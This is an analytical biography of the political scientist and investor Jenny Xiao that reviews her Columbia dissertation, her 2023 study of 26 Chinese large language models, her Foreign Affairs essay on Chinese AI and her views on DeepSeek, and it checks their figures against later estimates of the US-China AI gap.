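# Jenny Xiao: from political science to AI venture capital at Leonis Capital

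## Education, early writing and the move to OpenAI, 2016 to 2022

Jenny Xiao is a political scientist by training, a former researcher at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and a partner at Leonis Capital, a venture firm that invests in young AI companies. Readers outside investing may know her for two pieces from 2023 on Chinese AI: an early English-language study of China's large language models, written with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, and an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Large language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Most of the money in a venture fund comes from outside investors, called limited partners, and those at Leonis include researchers and executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Xiao's career is of interest because she has argued in public about how good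 Chinese AI is as a trained scholar, a former OpenAI researcher and an investor whose business depends on judging AI well.

### Hong Kong and Chicago

Xiao entered the University of Hong Kong in September 2016 and finished in June 2020 with first-class honors in political science and American studies and a minor in European studies. The dates come from a CV she wrote around the time she moved to Columbia. She spent the 2018–19 academic year on exchange at the University of Chicago and worked there the following summer as a research assistant to professors John Brehm and Michael Dawson. For most of that period she also assisted Kai Quek, a Hong Kong political scientist who studies war and peace through experiments. That summer she ran her own survey experiment on gender stereotypes in armed conflict.

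Xiao's training was in quantitative social science, and she added computing late. Under 2020 she listed a machine learning course and a data science certificate from IBM. As a senior, she was mainly interested in China's relations with the United States and the European Union and hoped to pursue a PhD in political science, according to *Jenny W. Xiao*, her author page at the Social Science Research Council in New York. She was a finalist for a Rhodes Scholarship in 2019, turned down a scholarship from Chicago in 2020 and chose Columbia.

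### From war and populism to chips

Xiao won a prize in 2019 for an essay about populism rather than China or technology. Xiao (2019), in *How to Defeat Populism*, a blog post for a university course, asked why Slovakia had elected Zuzana Caputova, a liberal lawyer who had never held office, while right-wing populists governed nearby. She credited the mass protests that followed the murder of a journalist, Caputova's appeal to conservative Catholics as well as liberals, and her habit of debating populist rivals without chasing their falsehoods. The longer SSRC version, also titled *How to Defeat Populism*, adds a finding by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth that 53 percent of peaceful civil campaigns succeed. But that figure measures how often governments give way to a campaign, not how often candidates win elections, and a single election cannot show which of the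 factors Xiao identified explained Caputova's victory. Xiao thought that the victory might be a turning point against populism. It was not one in Slovakia, where Robert Fico, the prime minister whom the protests had forced out in 2018, was back in office by the end of 2023.

In April 2019, the *Realist Review* published Xiao's essay "Forget about the Thucydides Trap: War between America and China is Extremely Unlikely". The Thucydides trap is Harvard scholar Graham Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, as Athens threatened Sparta. Xiao had entered the essay in the John Quincy Adams Society's student contest, where it earned one of four honorable mentions from more than 180 entries. The Society's *Introducing the winners of our 2019 Student Foreign Policy Essay Contest* (2019) includes an excerpt that sets out her core argument.

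Xiao reasoned backward from two possible outcomes, one in which China overtakes the United States and one in which it does not. She saw a large chance that China would never become strong enough to mount a challenge, in which case the Thucydides Trap would not apply. If China did become strong enough, she argued, nuclear weapons would still keep armed conflict in check. She concluded that the hawks on both sides were "simply too alarmist" and had drawn the wrong lesson from the Peloponnesian War.

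The forecast rests mostly on nuclear weapons, which deter war whether or not China catches up, so it hardly needs the claim about Chinese weakness. It also has a gap, because Xiao sorted the futures by the final balance of power, while theories of power transition place much of the danger in the years before that balance is reached. In those years the ruling state may prefer to fight before it falls behind, and the rising one may misjudge its own strength. A clash over Taiwan could start then without either government wanting a general war. No such war has come since 2019, which fits her forecast but would fit a much gloomier one almost as well, since a 2 percent risk of war each year leaves an 87 percent chance of seven years without one. In her 2023 essay, Xiao applied her doubts about Chinese strength and her complaint about alarmists to AI.

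In 2020 Xiao turned to technology in the regions she already studied. In January she gave a talk on "Hong Kong in the Age of High-Tech China" at a student conference in Boston. She had two papers for the April meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, one on Chinese nationalism and one called "Cooperation Amidst Fears: Europe and the Rise of High-Tech China".

That summer, Xiao wrote two commentaries closer to the policy disputes of the time for *AI Insights Weekly*, published by the Guangzhou think tank Intellisia. The first, in June, covered military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of moving technology and know-how between civilian companies, universities and the armed forces, and why it worried Washington. At the end of May, the Trump administration had barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to that policy from entering the United States.

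The August piece was titled "Chip Wars: How Can China Avoid Becoming the Next Japan?" Japanese firms led the world in memory chips in the 1980s but lost their lead in the decade after the United States pressed Japan into a semiconductor trade agreement, though Korean competition also contributed a good deal. In the same month as Xiao's commentary, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules that kept chips made with American technology from the Chinese company Huawei. The title presents the problem from China's side, as one of getting through American pressure with its chip industry intact. In her doctoral work, she later studied the same problem with formal models.

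She also helped that year with the Chinese translation of "Towards Trustworthy AI Development", a report that OpenAI published in April 2020 with researchers from many other institutions. The translation is the earliest tie to OpenAI on her CV. The report is about how outsiders can verify what AI developers claim about their systems. Its proposals include third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and ways of measuring how much computing power a project uses.

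From July to September 2020, Xiao was a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study dangers to humanity's long-term future, including advanced AI, and Oxford closed it in 2024. In those years it housed the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to an OECD profile of Jade Leung, the center's first head of research. The center later published Xiao's study of Chinese models. Xiao gave no topic for her fellowship, but her list of research in progress included a project called "Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Foreign Policy" and another on how people weigh national interests against the greater good. She began her doctorate at Columbia in September on a Dean's Fellowship.

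### OpenAI

Sometime in the next two years, Xiao joined OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI Researcher turned VC on what we're missing on the AI Bubble* (2026), she left her PhD program to become a researcher there, then left one week after the debut of ChatGPT to cofound Leonis. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, which puts her departure in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025) calls her "an early employee and researcher", and Leonis Capital uses nearly the same words. None of the three sources gives her start date, her team or any description of her work beyond a job title. Bloomberg Law also dates Leonis to 2021, which is at least eleven months before she left OpenAI to cofound it by Fortune's account.

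Xiao was early to OpenAI in the sense that she arrived before ChatGPT and the boom that followed. OpenAI opened in December 2015, before she started university. She was a student in Hong Kong until June 2020, a fellow at Oxford until September and then a doctoral student at Columbia in New York, and her CV from that time lists no OpenAI job. If she joined after starting at Columbia, as Fortune reports, OpenAI was by then nearly five years old, if not older, and had already released GPT-3, the language model that made it well known among specialists. On these dates, she was there for at most about two years and three months.

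The title "researcher" is even vaguer. OpenAI employed researchers to study policy and the social effects of AI as well as to build models. At least one person had moved from Oxford to the policy side. Jade Leung, previously the governance center's head of research and partnerships, became governance lead at OpenAI, according to the OECD profile. Given her background, Xiao may have taken the same path, but that is a guess. Her role at OpenAI has some bearing on how to read her later work, because Leonis Capital presents her as the partner who brings "technical depth", with OpenAI as the main credential. Two years there could have taught her a great deal about how LLMs are made, but her job title does not show that she made them.

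### The Columbia doctorate

Public accounts differ on whether Xiao finished her PhD. Leonis Capital stated in 2025 that she received one from Columbia, and Informa's *Jenny Xiao*, a speaker profile for a 2027 venture conference in Berlin, says the same. Fortune's coverage implies that she dropped out.

Xiao very probably completed her doctorate at Columbia. The university's repository holds a Ph.D. dissertation in political science by Wenquan Xiao, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, and lists Allison Carnegie as the adviser. The link to Jenny Xiao is a strong inference. Her CV names her as Jenny Wenquan Xiao, a doctoral student in that department with a project on AI and Chinese foreign policy, and the 2019 course post on Slovakia has "Jenny W. Xiao" in the title line and "Wenquan Xiao" as the student author. Most likely, she left Columbia for OpenAI and completed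 the degree afterward, in which case Fortune described her departure correctly but left out her return. Columbia put the dissertation online on March 5, 2025, though the degree itself may be somewhat older.

Xiao's PhD is in political science, though *Leonis Capital*, a page from the Japanese conference organizer TEAMZ, says it is in "AI and economics". That phrase loosely describes the contents of the degree, which covered international political economy, the branch of political science that studies how states use and fight over trade, money and technology.

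In the first paper of her dissertation, Xiao examines how much a government should invest in a strategic industry when the investment may provoke other countries to cut off access to their technology and markets. She models this as a game in which the best level of spending depends on the sector, particularly how much capital it needs and how much it relies on global networks. She then compares semiconductors and AI in China with space technology and robotics in the United States.

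In the second paper, Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to fade, rather than when it is greatest. She calls this "calculated coercion". A supplier that expects its customer to become self-sufficient has a reason to use its leverage while it lasts, so the customer's drive for independence can bring on the cutoff it was meant to guard against. Xiao applies the idea to American controls on chip exports to China, Russia's use of energy exports against Europe, and China's restraint, up to then, in using its hold over manufacturing.

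The American case is disputable because Chinese firms still bought their most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, abroad when Washington acted. The claim about Chinese restraint was soon out of date. In April 2025, a month after the dissertation went online, Beijing answered new American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them, at a time when China still refined the great majority of the world's supply. A defender of the theory could reply that China's leverage was already shrinking because Western governments had begun to pay for their own mines and refineries. That reply would be more convincing if the theory defined in advance how large a decline counts.

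The third paper is about how states judge each other's technology by watching companies. Its case is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Xiao used a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and a technique called synthetic control, which compares the subject with a weighted mix of other cases that tracked it closely before an event and treats the gap that opens afterward as the event's effect. She found a significant rise in the Chinese military's publications on AI and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

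China also reorganized its armed forces around the start of 2016 and adopted a national AI plan in July 2017. Either could have raised the number of military papers on AI even if the board game had no effect, and synthetic control removes such influences only if they also affected the comparison cases. Her qualitative analysis is better evidence than the count on the narrower question of whether Chinese officers took a private company's program as a measure of American power, and it supports the view that they did.

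## The study of 26 Chinese AI models, 2023

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) came out in April 2023, about four months after Xiao left OpenAI, and lists her affiliation as Columbia. It reviews 26 models that Chinese laboratories released between December 2020 and November 2022. Ding and Xiao knew of no earlier in-depth analysis in English. The last entry dates from November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out, so the findings describe Chinese AI just before the chatbot boom.

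### How the study worked

The paper covers 26 "large-scale pre-trained models", which are close to what other researchers call foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Some of the 26 generate text, and others generate images or video. Ding and Xiao aimed to include the most significant models, judged by parameter count (how many numbers inside the model are set by training) and training compute (the total number of calculations used in training).

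For each model, they recorded who built it and who funded it, the data and hardware used, its scores on standard benchmark tests, any discussion of ethics or governance, and the rules for access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs, some of whom had worked on the models, and read Chinese discussion of the models on WeChat, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and in mainstream media.

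A sample like this can show what the leading projects had in common, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that something never happens in China. It is much weaker evidence of how common anything is, because the list is not exhaustive, it leaves out work that labs kept private, and there is no matching set of Western models. The 26 models also differ greatly in scale, but each counts equally in the study's totals. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 has 245 billion parameters, while ConSERT, from a Beijing university and the delivery company Meituan, has 345 million and took a few minutes to train on one chip.

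### Parameters and the WuDao 2.0 announcement

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-sponsored institute, announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described WuDao as "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". Coco Feng of the *South China Morning Post* called it the world's most sophisticated language model.

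Ding and Xiao showed that this coverage had misunderstood the announcement. WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, including a language model, an image generator and two systems that handled both text and pictures. The models they name add up to a little over 300 billion parameters, based on the sizes in the study's table. No paper clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not check what it did. Even the published comparisons with GPT-3 were doubtful, because the testers may have worded their prompts differently.

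Parameter counts had also become a poor guide to a model's power. Several of the largest Chinese systems used a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many smaller networks and sends each piece of text through only some of them. Such a model can have trillions of parameters but use only a small share of them on any one word. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, and Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Baidu, estimates that training GPT-3 would have taken 28 days on 2,048 of the same chips. That is about 11 times as much chip time as M6-10T used.

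### Checking the training compute

Training compute is a better measure, and the study reports it in two ways. The text uses petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table gives the number of operations for 17 of the 26 models.

Alibaba had planned to train its language model PLUG for 120 days but cut the run to 35, which used an estimated 427 petaFLOP/s-days. At 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations per petaFLOP/s-day, that is about 3.7 × 10²² operations, close to the 3.6 × 10²² in the table.

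The text and table give different figures for the compute used to train Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while the table gives 4.2 × 10²², less than a seventh as much. The higher figure, like the 2,048 chips and 28 days, comes from Sun and colleagues' estimate of what a model like GPT-3 would need. They included that estimate to explain how hard such training is, before discussing Titan, which they were still training when they published.

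The mistake matters because Ding and Xiao offer Titan as one of two examples of Chinese models that matched or passed GPT-3 in compute. Their other example is Yuan 1.0, at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days against roughly 3,650 for GPT-3. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives that figure, but it counts eight operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), while the usual estimate is six. Inspur's engineers counted the extra operations because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which uses chip time but doesn't train the model any further. At six operations, Yuan comes to about 3,070 petaFLOP/s-days, about 16 percent below GPT-3.

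The table also has errors that make Chinese models look weaker than they were. It lists GLM-130B, a language model from Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI, as trained on 96 Nvidia chips for two months. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, report 96 servers with eight chips in each. The entry for ERNIE 3.0, Titan's smaller predecessor, is too low by a factor of nearly 10,000. Applying the six-operation rule to the published parameter and token counts gives quite different results:

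| Model | Operations in the study's table | Operations at six per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | not in the sample | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 (Baidu, 2021) | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.25 × 10²² |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur, 2021) | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.65 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua and Zhipu.AI, 2022) | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.12 × 10²³ |

A Chinese model in the sample matched GPT-3's compute, as the study claims, but that model was GLM-130B. It reached that level in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, whereas the study's two examples would put the date in late 2021.

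### What undertraining means

A model is undertrained if its developers stop training it while it is still learning, usually because they have used too little text for its size. The study's example is PanGu-α, Huawei's 207-billion-parameter language model. According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei's team stopped after 40 billion tokens, or about one token for every five parameters. GPT-3 was trained on nearly two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind used in 2022 to show that more data could matter as much as more parameters, was trained on about 20.

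Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that their models were "still under-trained", because the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was still falling when they stopped. The full model's loss ended at 2.49, only 0.09 lower than that of a version with 13 billion parameters, about one-sixteenth the size. They ran their main benchmark comparisons on the smaller versions, so the evidence for the "superior performance" that the study's table credits to the 207-billion-parameter model is mostly samples of its writing.

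The 40 billion figure may be wrong, however. The training schedule in the Huawei paper works out to about 409 billion tokens, ten times as many, which would give PanGu-α slightly more text per parameter than GPT-3. Ding and Xiao use the model as evidence that a shortage of compute held Chinese developers back. Huawei did move half of the 2,048 processors to other experiments partway through training, which suggests that it had too few. But if the larger token count is right, the shortage harmed this model much less than Ding and Xiao thought.

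### Nvidia chips and state labs

Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips. Going by the table, these were PanGu-α and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Zidong Taichu, which both used Huawei's Ascend processors, and BaGuaLu, which ran on a Sunway supercomputer with what Ding and Xiao call "rather dated" processors. Of the other 23, the table names Nvidia for 16, including Titan, which also used Huawei chips, and gives no chip maker for seven.

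Even so, Nvidia was the standard choice. Of the 26 models, 22 came out before October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The count therefore shows what Chinese labs preferred while they could still buy almost any chip, and is weak evidence of how well they would manage without Nvidia.

Ding and Xiao singled out three government-sponsored labs: BAAI in Beijing, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. All three opened in 2017 or 2018. China had usually funded research through grants from its national science foundation. The new labs combined government money with university scientists and company engineers, and often funded or built models themselves. Ding and Xiao thought this "big science" approach might suit expensive models better. They also reported that it had failed embarrassingly in April 2022, when readers found more than ten plagiarized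 sections in a 200-page BAAI literature review with nearly 100 coauthors.

Eleven of the 26 models had at least one of the three labs among their developers, but 11 had Alibaba or Baidu, so the same table could support a story about big technology companies. That story fits later events better. By 2024 private companies led the vast majority of generative AI development in China, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led the WuDao project, founded a company, Zhipu.AI, with his team to develop WuDao's uses, according to Tsinghua University. Zhipu.AI, now called Z.ai, released a model in June 2026 that took first place on some global benchmarks, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

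Other researchers also used the study's material on state labs. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that universities were falling behind companies in training large models because they could not afford the computing power. They suggested that the divide might be narrower in China, and cited a 2022 draft of Ding and Xiao's study for the claim that BAAI gave its researchers an "unrivaled level of support". The study shows that BAAI supplied compute and took part in many projects, but it has no budget figures to support "unrivaled". The citing team also had a prior connection to the study, since one of its members, Lennart Heim, had helped Ding and Xiao with their compute estimates.

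### Ethics and technonationalism

Ding and Xiao found some discussion of ethics or governance in the papers or announcements for 12 of their 26 models, although Western commentators had often said that Chinese AI researchers ignored ethics. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, had written that a paper with no discussion of bias was typical of Chinese research organizations. The discussions Ding and Xiao found were mainly about bias, misuse and environmental harm. Inspur's researchers, for example, showed that a prompt about patriarchy could lead Yuan 1.0 to write that women's social status depends on their fertility. M6-10T's developers admitted that they could not remove all the hateful and violent material from its training data, and recommended limiting access to some models.

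Twelve examples disprove the claim that such discussion was absent, but showing that it was as common as in the West would require a count of Western papers by the same rules. The standard was also low, since a paper could meet it by noting that a faster training method used less energy. The authors warned against taking the rhetoric at face value.

They tested access more directly by applying to use four Chinese systems. Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B asked applicants for their background and intended use. BAAI's WuDao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform had no similar screening.

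Ding and Xiao use "technonationalism" for the habit of treating a company's technical success as the nation's. Huawei advertised that it had trained PanGu-α entirely on domestic hardware and software. BAAI's developers compared WuDao 2.0 with models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and claimed records on nine international benchmarks. The state-run Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) similarly presented WuDao as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

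There was anxiety as well as pride. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". The warning was reasonable. According to a timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting to its models in 2024. It is harder to tell how widely the Chinese public shared these feelings, because many of the study's examples came from companies and institutes with something to promote.

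### "Not far behind"

Ding and Xiao judged that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones, based partly on their size. Huawei passed GPT-3's parameter count 11 months after OpenAI announced the model, and Inspur passed it after 17 months. Ding and Xiao called size a rough proxy, and their own account of WuDao 2.0 is a good reason to give it little weight.

The benchmark results are better evidence. An English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. NÜWA, a model for images and video, had the best results on eight tasks, though one of its two developers was Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. CogView and Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG reportedly beat OpenAI's DALL-E at making images, after their developers translated the captions between English and Chinese. The developers reported all these scores themselves, and they chose the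 tests and the rival models.

Those rivals were also getting old. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2022 that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by 0.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. That was a real achievement for an open model, but GPT-3 dated from 2020. By the time the study came out, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then, in March 2023, GPT-4, and no model in the sample had been built to compete with either. "Not far behind" fairly describes how Chinese models compared with GPT-3 and the first DALL-E, but it was already too generous by April 2023. Later that year, in *Foreign Affairs*, Xiao drew on the study to argue that Americans were overestimating Chinese AI.

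## The argument that Americans overestimate Chinese AI, 2023 to 2026

*Foreign Affairs* published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* on June 2, 2023. Xiao wrote it with Ding and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who was also on OpenAI's board at the time. A CSET summary of the article mentions only Toner. The article attributes only one item to Xiao alone, a private conversation with a Chinese chief executive, although its chip figures come from her study with Ding.

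The essay was as much about American regulation as about China. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that regulation might slow American companies enough for China or another country to move faster. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, called the American position "relatively precarious" the same month. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had claimed in 2021 that China was not letting regulation stop anything. Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that the United States could regulate AI because China was in no position to surge ahead.

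### The case against alarm

They first argued that Chinese language models trailed the best American ones by "years, not months". Chinese AI researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. They also cited the misleading publicity around WuDao 2.0 and the example of Ernie Bot, Baidu's rival to ChatGPT. Baidu had launched it with prerecorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and early users found that it did poorly at basic math and translation.

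They also argued that China depended on the countries it was trying to catch up with. Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted research published abroad, so if innovation slowed elsewhere, Chinese progress would probably slow too. The labs also needed American hardware, because Chinese factories could make only chips several generations old. By their count, 17 Chinese models used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones.

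Chinese politics added to developers' difficulties. A language model will write about almost anything a user brings up, and developers had only crude ways to keep it off forbidden subjects. A mistake could seriously harm a Chinese company, so companies had to put caution ahead of usefulness. The chief executive who spoke to Xiao joked that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Rules in force since January 2023 made companies responsible for dispelling rumors that their products spread, and draft rules from April would have made developers verify that their training data was true.

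Toner, Xiao and Ding ended with a comparison to the Cold War, when American officials made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. They wanted Congress to pass enforceable rules on AI and not be deterred by a similar mistake about China.

American officials have underestimated rivals as well as overestimated them. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one in August 1949. The analogy is therefore a reason to check the evidence on China, but not a way to predict what it will show.

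### "Years, not months"

The evidence was uneven. The chip figures came from Ding and Xiao's dataset, although its table names Nvidia for only 16 models. The rules were public documents. But the most important number, two or three years, came from conversations with researchers whom the authors did not name or count. Researchers inside Chinese labs were well placed to know, but may have had reasons to play down their work, such as modesty or a wish for more funding. The joke about counting to ten expresses one executive's feelings about censorship but doesn't establish how much it harmed his industry.

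Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao had judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain part of the change, because their study mainly compared Chinese models with GPT-3, while the essay compared them with the leading American models of mid-2023. But GPT-4 was already out when Ding and Xiao published the study.

The two verdicts also use different standards. GLM-130B caught up with GPT-3 about two years after GPT-3 came out. Chinese labs were "not far behind" if the standard is whether they could build such a model, but the essay focused on the two-year delay, which better suited an argument for regulation. It also allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

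### Xiao on DeepSeek

Chinese models narrowed the gap sooner than the essay suggested. In December 2024, DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, released a model called V3. It matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, on many benchmarks. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1, which had been available in preview for four months. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

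Within days, Xiao described the episode as a triumph of open source over closed source, according to Garfinkle (2025) in *The lessons and laments of DeepSeek, according to VCs*, a Fortune newsletter. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could use or modify it. Xiao said that OpenAI's case for being a closed company rested on having a "moat", a lasting advantage over rivals, and that DeepSeek was undermining it. She added that DeepSeek had been around since 2023 and that Doubao, a popular chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, deserved more coverage. From this, Garfinkle drew her own inference that Americans should pay more attention to Chinese AI.

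Xiao's claim about open source looks too strong so far. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Closed models still lead, but the lead is small, and a company that spends billions on each new model may struggle to earn the money back in that time. Xiao also had an interest in the matter, because cheap open models help the kind of young companies that Leonis invests in.

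DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million, and many investors did not believe it. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek* that Xiao had read the technical papers and was more inclined than some to think the figure possible. She also said that American tech giants had so much money that many of their chips sat idle, but she gave no numbers.

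A week later, on February 5, Xiao and her Leonis partner Jay Zhao published a longer analysis, Leonis Capital's *DeepSeek*. They called the story that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $5.5 million "totally overblown" and guessed that it had spent closer to $1 billion on infrastructure. This does not contradict what Xiao had told Fortune, because the $5.5 million is the cost of one training run, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips, and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the hardware.

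Xiao was right to take the smaller figure seriously. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each. To finish in that time, its Nvidia H800 chips had to run at about a third of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run.

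Xiao and Zhao thought V3 was a bigger technical advance than the more famous R1. They credited its low cost to its mixture-of-experts design, a method that cuts the memory needed for long conversations, and unusually low-level programming of Nvidia's chips, a skill they traced to High-Flyer's trading business. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a paper from the Alan Turing Institute in London, also credits clever engineering and describes similar methods in other Chinese models released in the same weeks.

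Their account of R1 is less reliable. They described a graph in which o1's performance stayed roughly flat "during training" while R1's climbed past it. This is almost certainly a chart from DeepSeek's paper, where the lines for o1 are flat because they mark the scores of a finished model. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that o1 also improved steadily with more training. The mistake made DeepSeek's method look better than OpenAI's, though the chart did not compare how the two models improved during training.

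The Leonis analysis was still a large change from 2023, when Xiao described Chinese labs as mainly reproducing and adjusting foreign work. She now credited one of them with methods that American labs were studying. In January 2026, she discussed the possibility of another "DeepSeek" moment in an interview with Fortune.

DeepSeek fits some of the earlier argument. It trained V3 on American chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had started buying Nvidia chips by the thousand as early as 2021, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Liang believed that most Chinese companies were used to following rather than innovating, and he set out to change that. Joshua Kushner complained that DeepSeek had trained its model "off of leading U.S. frontier models", which would make it another follower of American labs. His firm, Thrive Capital, had invested in OpenAI, but Recorded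 Future also warned Western companies to guard against rivals who train models on their outputs.

### The gap after 2023

Since DeepSeek, estimates of the capability gap have been in months. Recorded Future, a security company, used public Elo ratings, which rank models by how often they win head-to-head comparisons. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to reach each level set by American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran its own benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

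| Source | Period covered | How far China trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | At least two or three years |
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | Three to six months |
| Epoch AI | From 2023 on | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About eight months |

CAISI may have some reason to find an American lead, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as key to advancing American leadership in AI. But its figure is close to Epoch AI's. Recorded Future's figure is lower, perhaps because many Elo ratings depend on which answer people prefer, and a model can please people on everyday questions well before it can do the hardest work.

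Other comparisons make the race look closer. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), though a small gap in scores can still take months to close. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

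"Years, not months" fairly described China's lag up to June 2023 but was wrong about what came next. The best-documented Chinese success by then was GLM-130B's narrow win over GPT-3, which had taken about two years. The longest lag in Epoch AI's record is 14 months, so on that index a Chinese model had reached GPT-4's level by about May 2024. The researchers who spoke to Toner, Xiao and Ding were probably describing how long China had taken to match earlier models, but a decision about regulation depends on how long it will take to match the newest ones.

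A weaker claim in the essay, that China did not seem poised to surge ahead, has held up better. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

They were also right that chips would remain a problem for China. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, according to the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl in *Foreign Affairs*. But they did not foresee how little this would hold back the best Chinese models. The sevenfold American advantage in computing power has coincided with a lead of about seven months. One likely reason is that matching a known result takes less computing power than reaching it first, because followers can skip the failed experiments. The shortage may hurt Chinese companies more when they try to serve large numbers of customers, since every answer a model gives also uses computing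 power.

Censorship and regulation turned out to matter less than the essay suggested. In July 2023 Beijing finalized the rules it had drafted in April. It asked companies to take steps to improve the accuracy of their training data, not to guarantee it, and exempted models they did not offer to the public. By January 2025 China had registered 302 generative AI services. Recorded Future judged that the rules probably slowed public products but were unlikely to hold back frontier work.

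### The charge of complacency

Some analysts think Americans have instead underestimated Chinese AI. Farrell Gregory and Samuel Hammond argue in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs, that the reaction to DeepSeek showed how complacent Americans had become about China's lag. They especially blame the beliefs that a shortage of advanced chips ruled out Chinese breakthroughs and that Chinese companies can copy but not innovate. They do not name the 2023 essay, but it made milder versions of both points.

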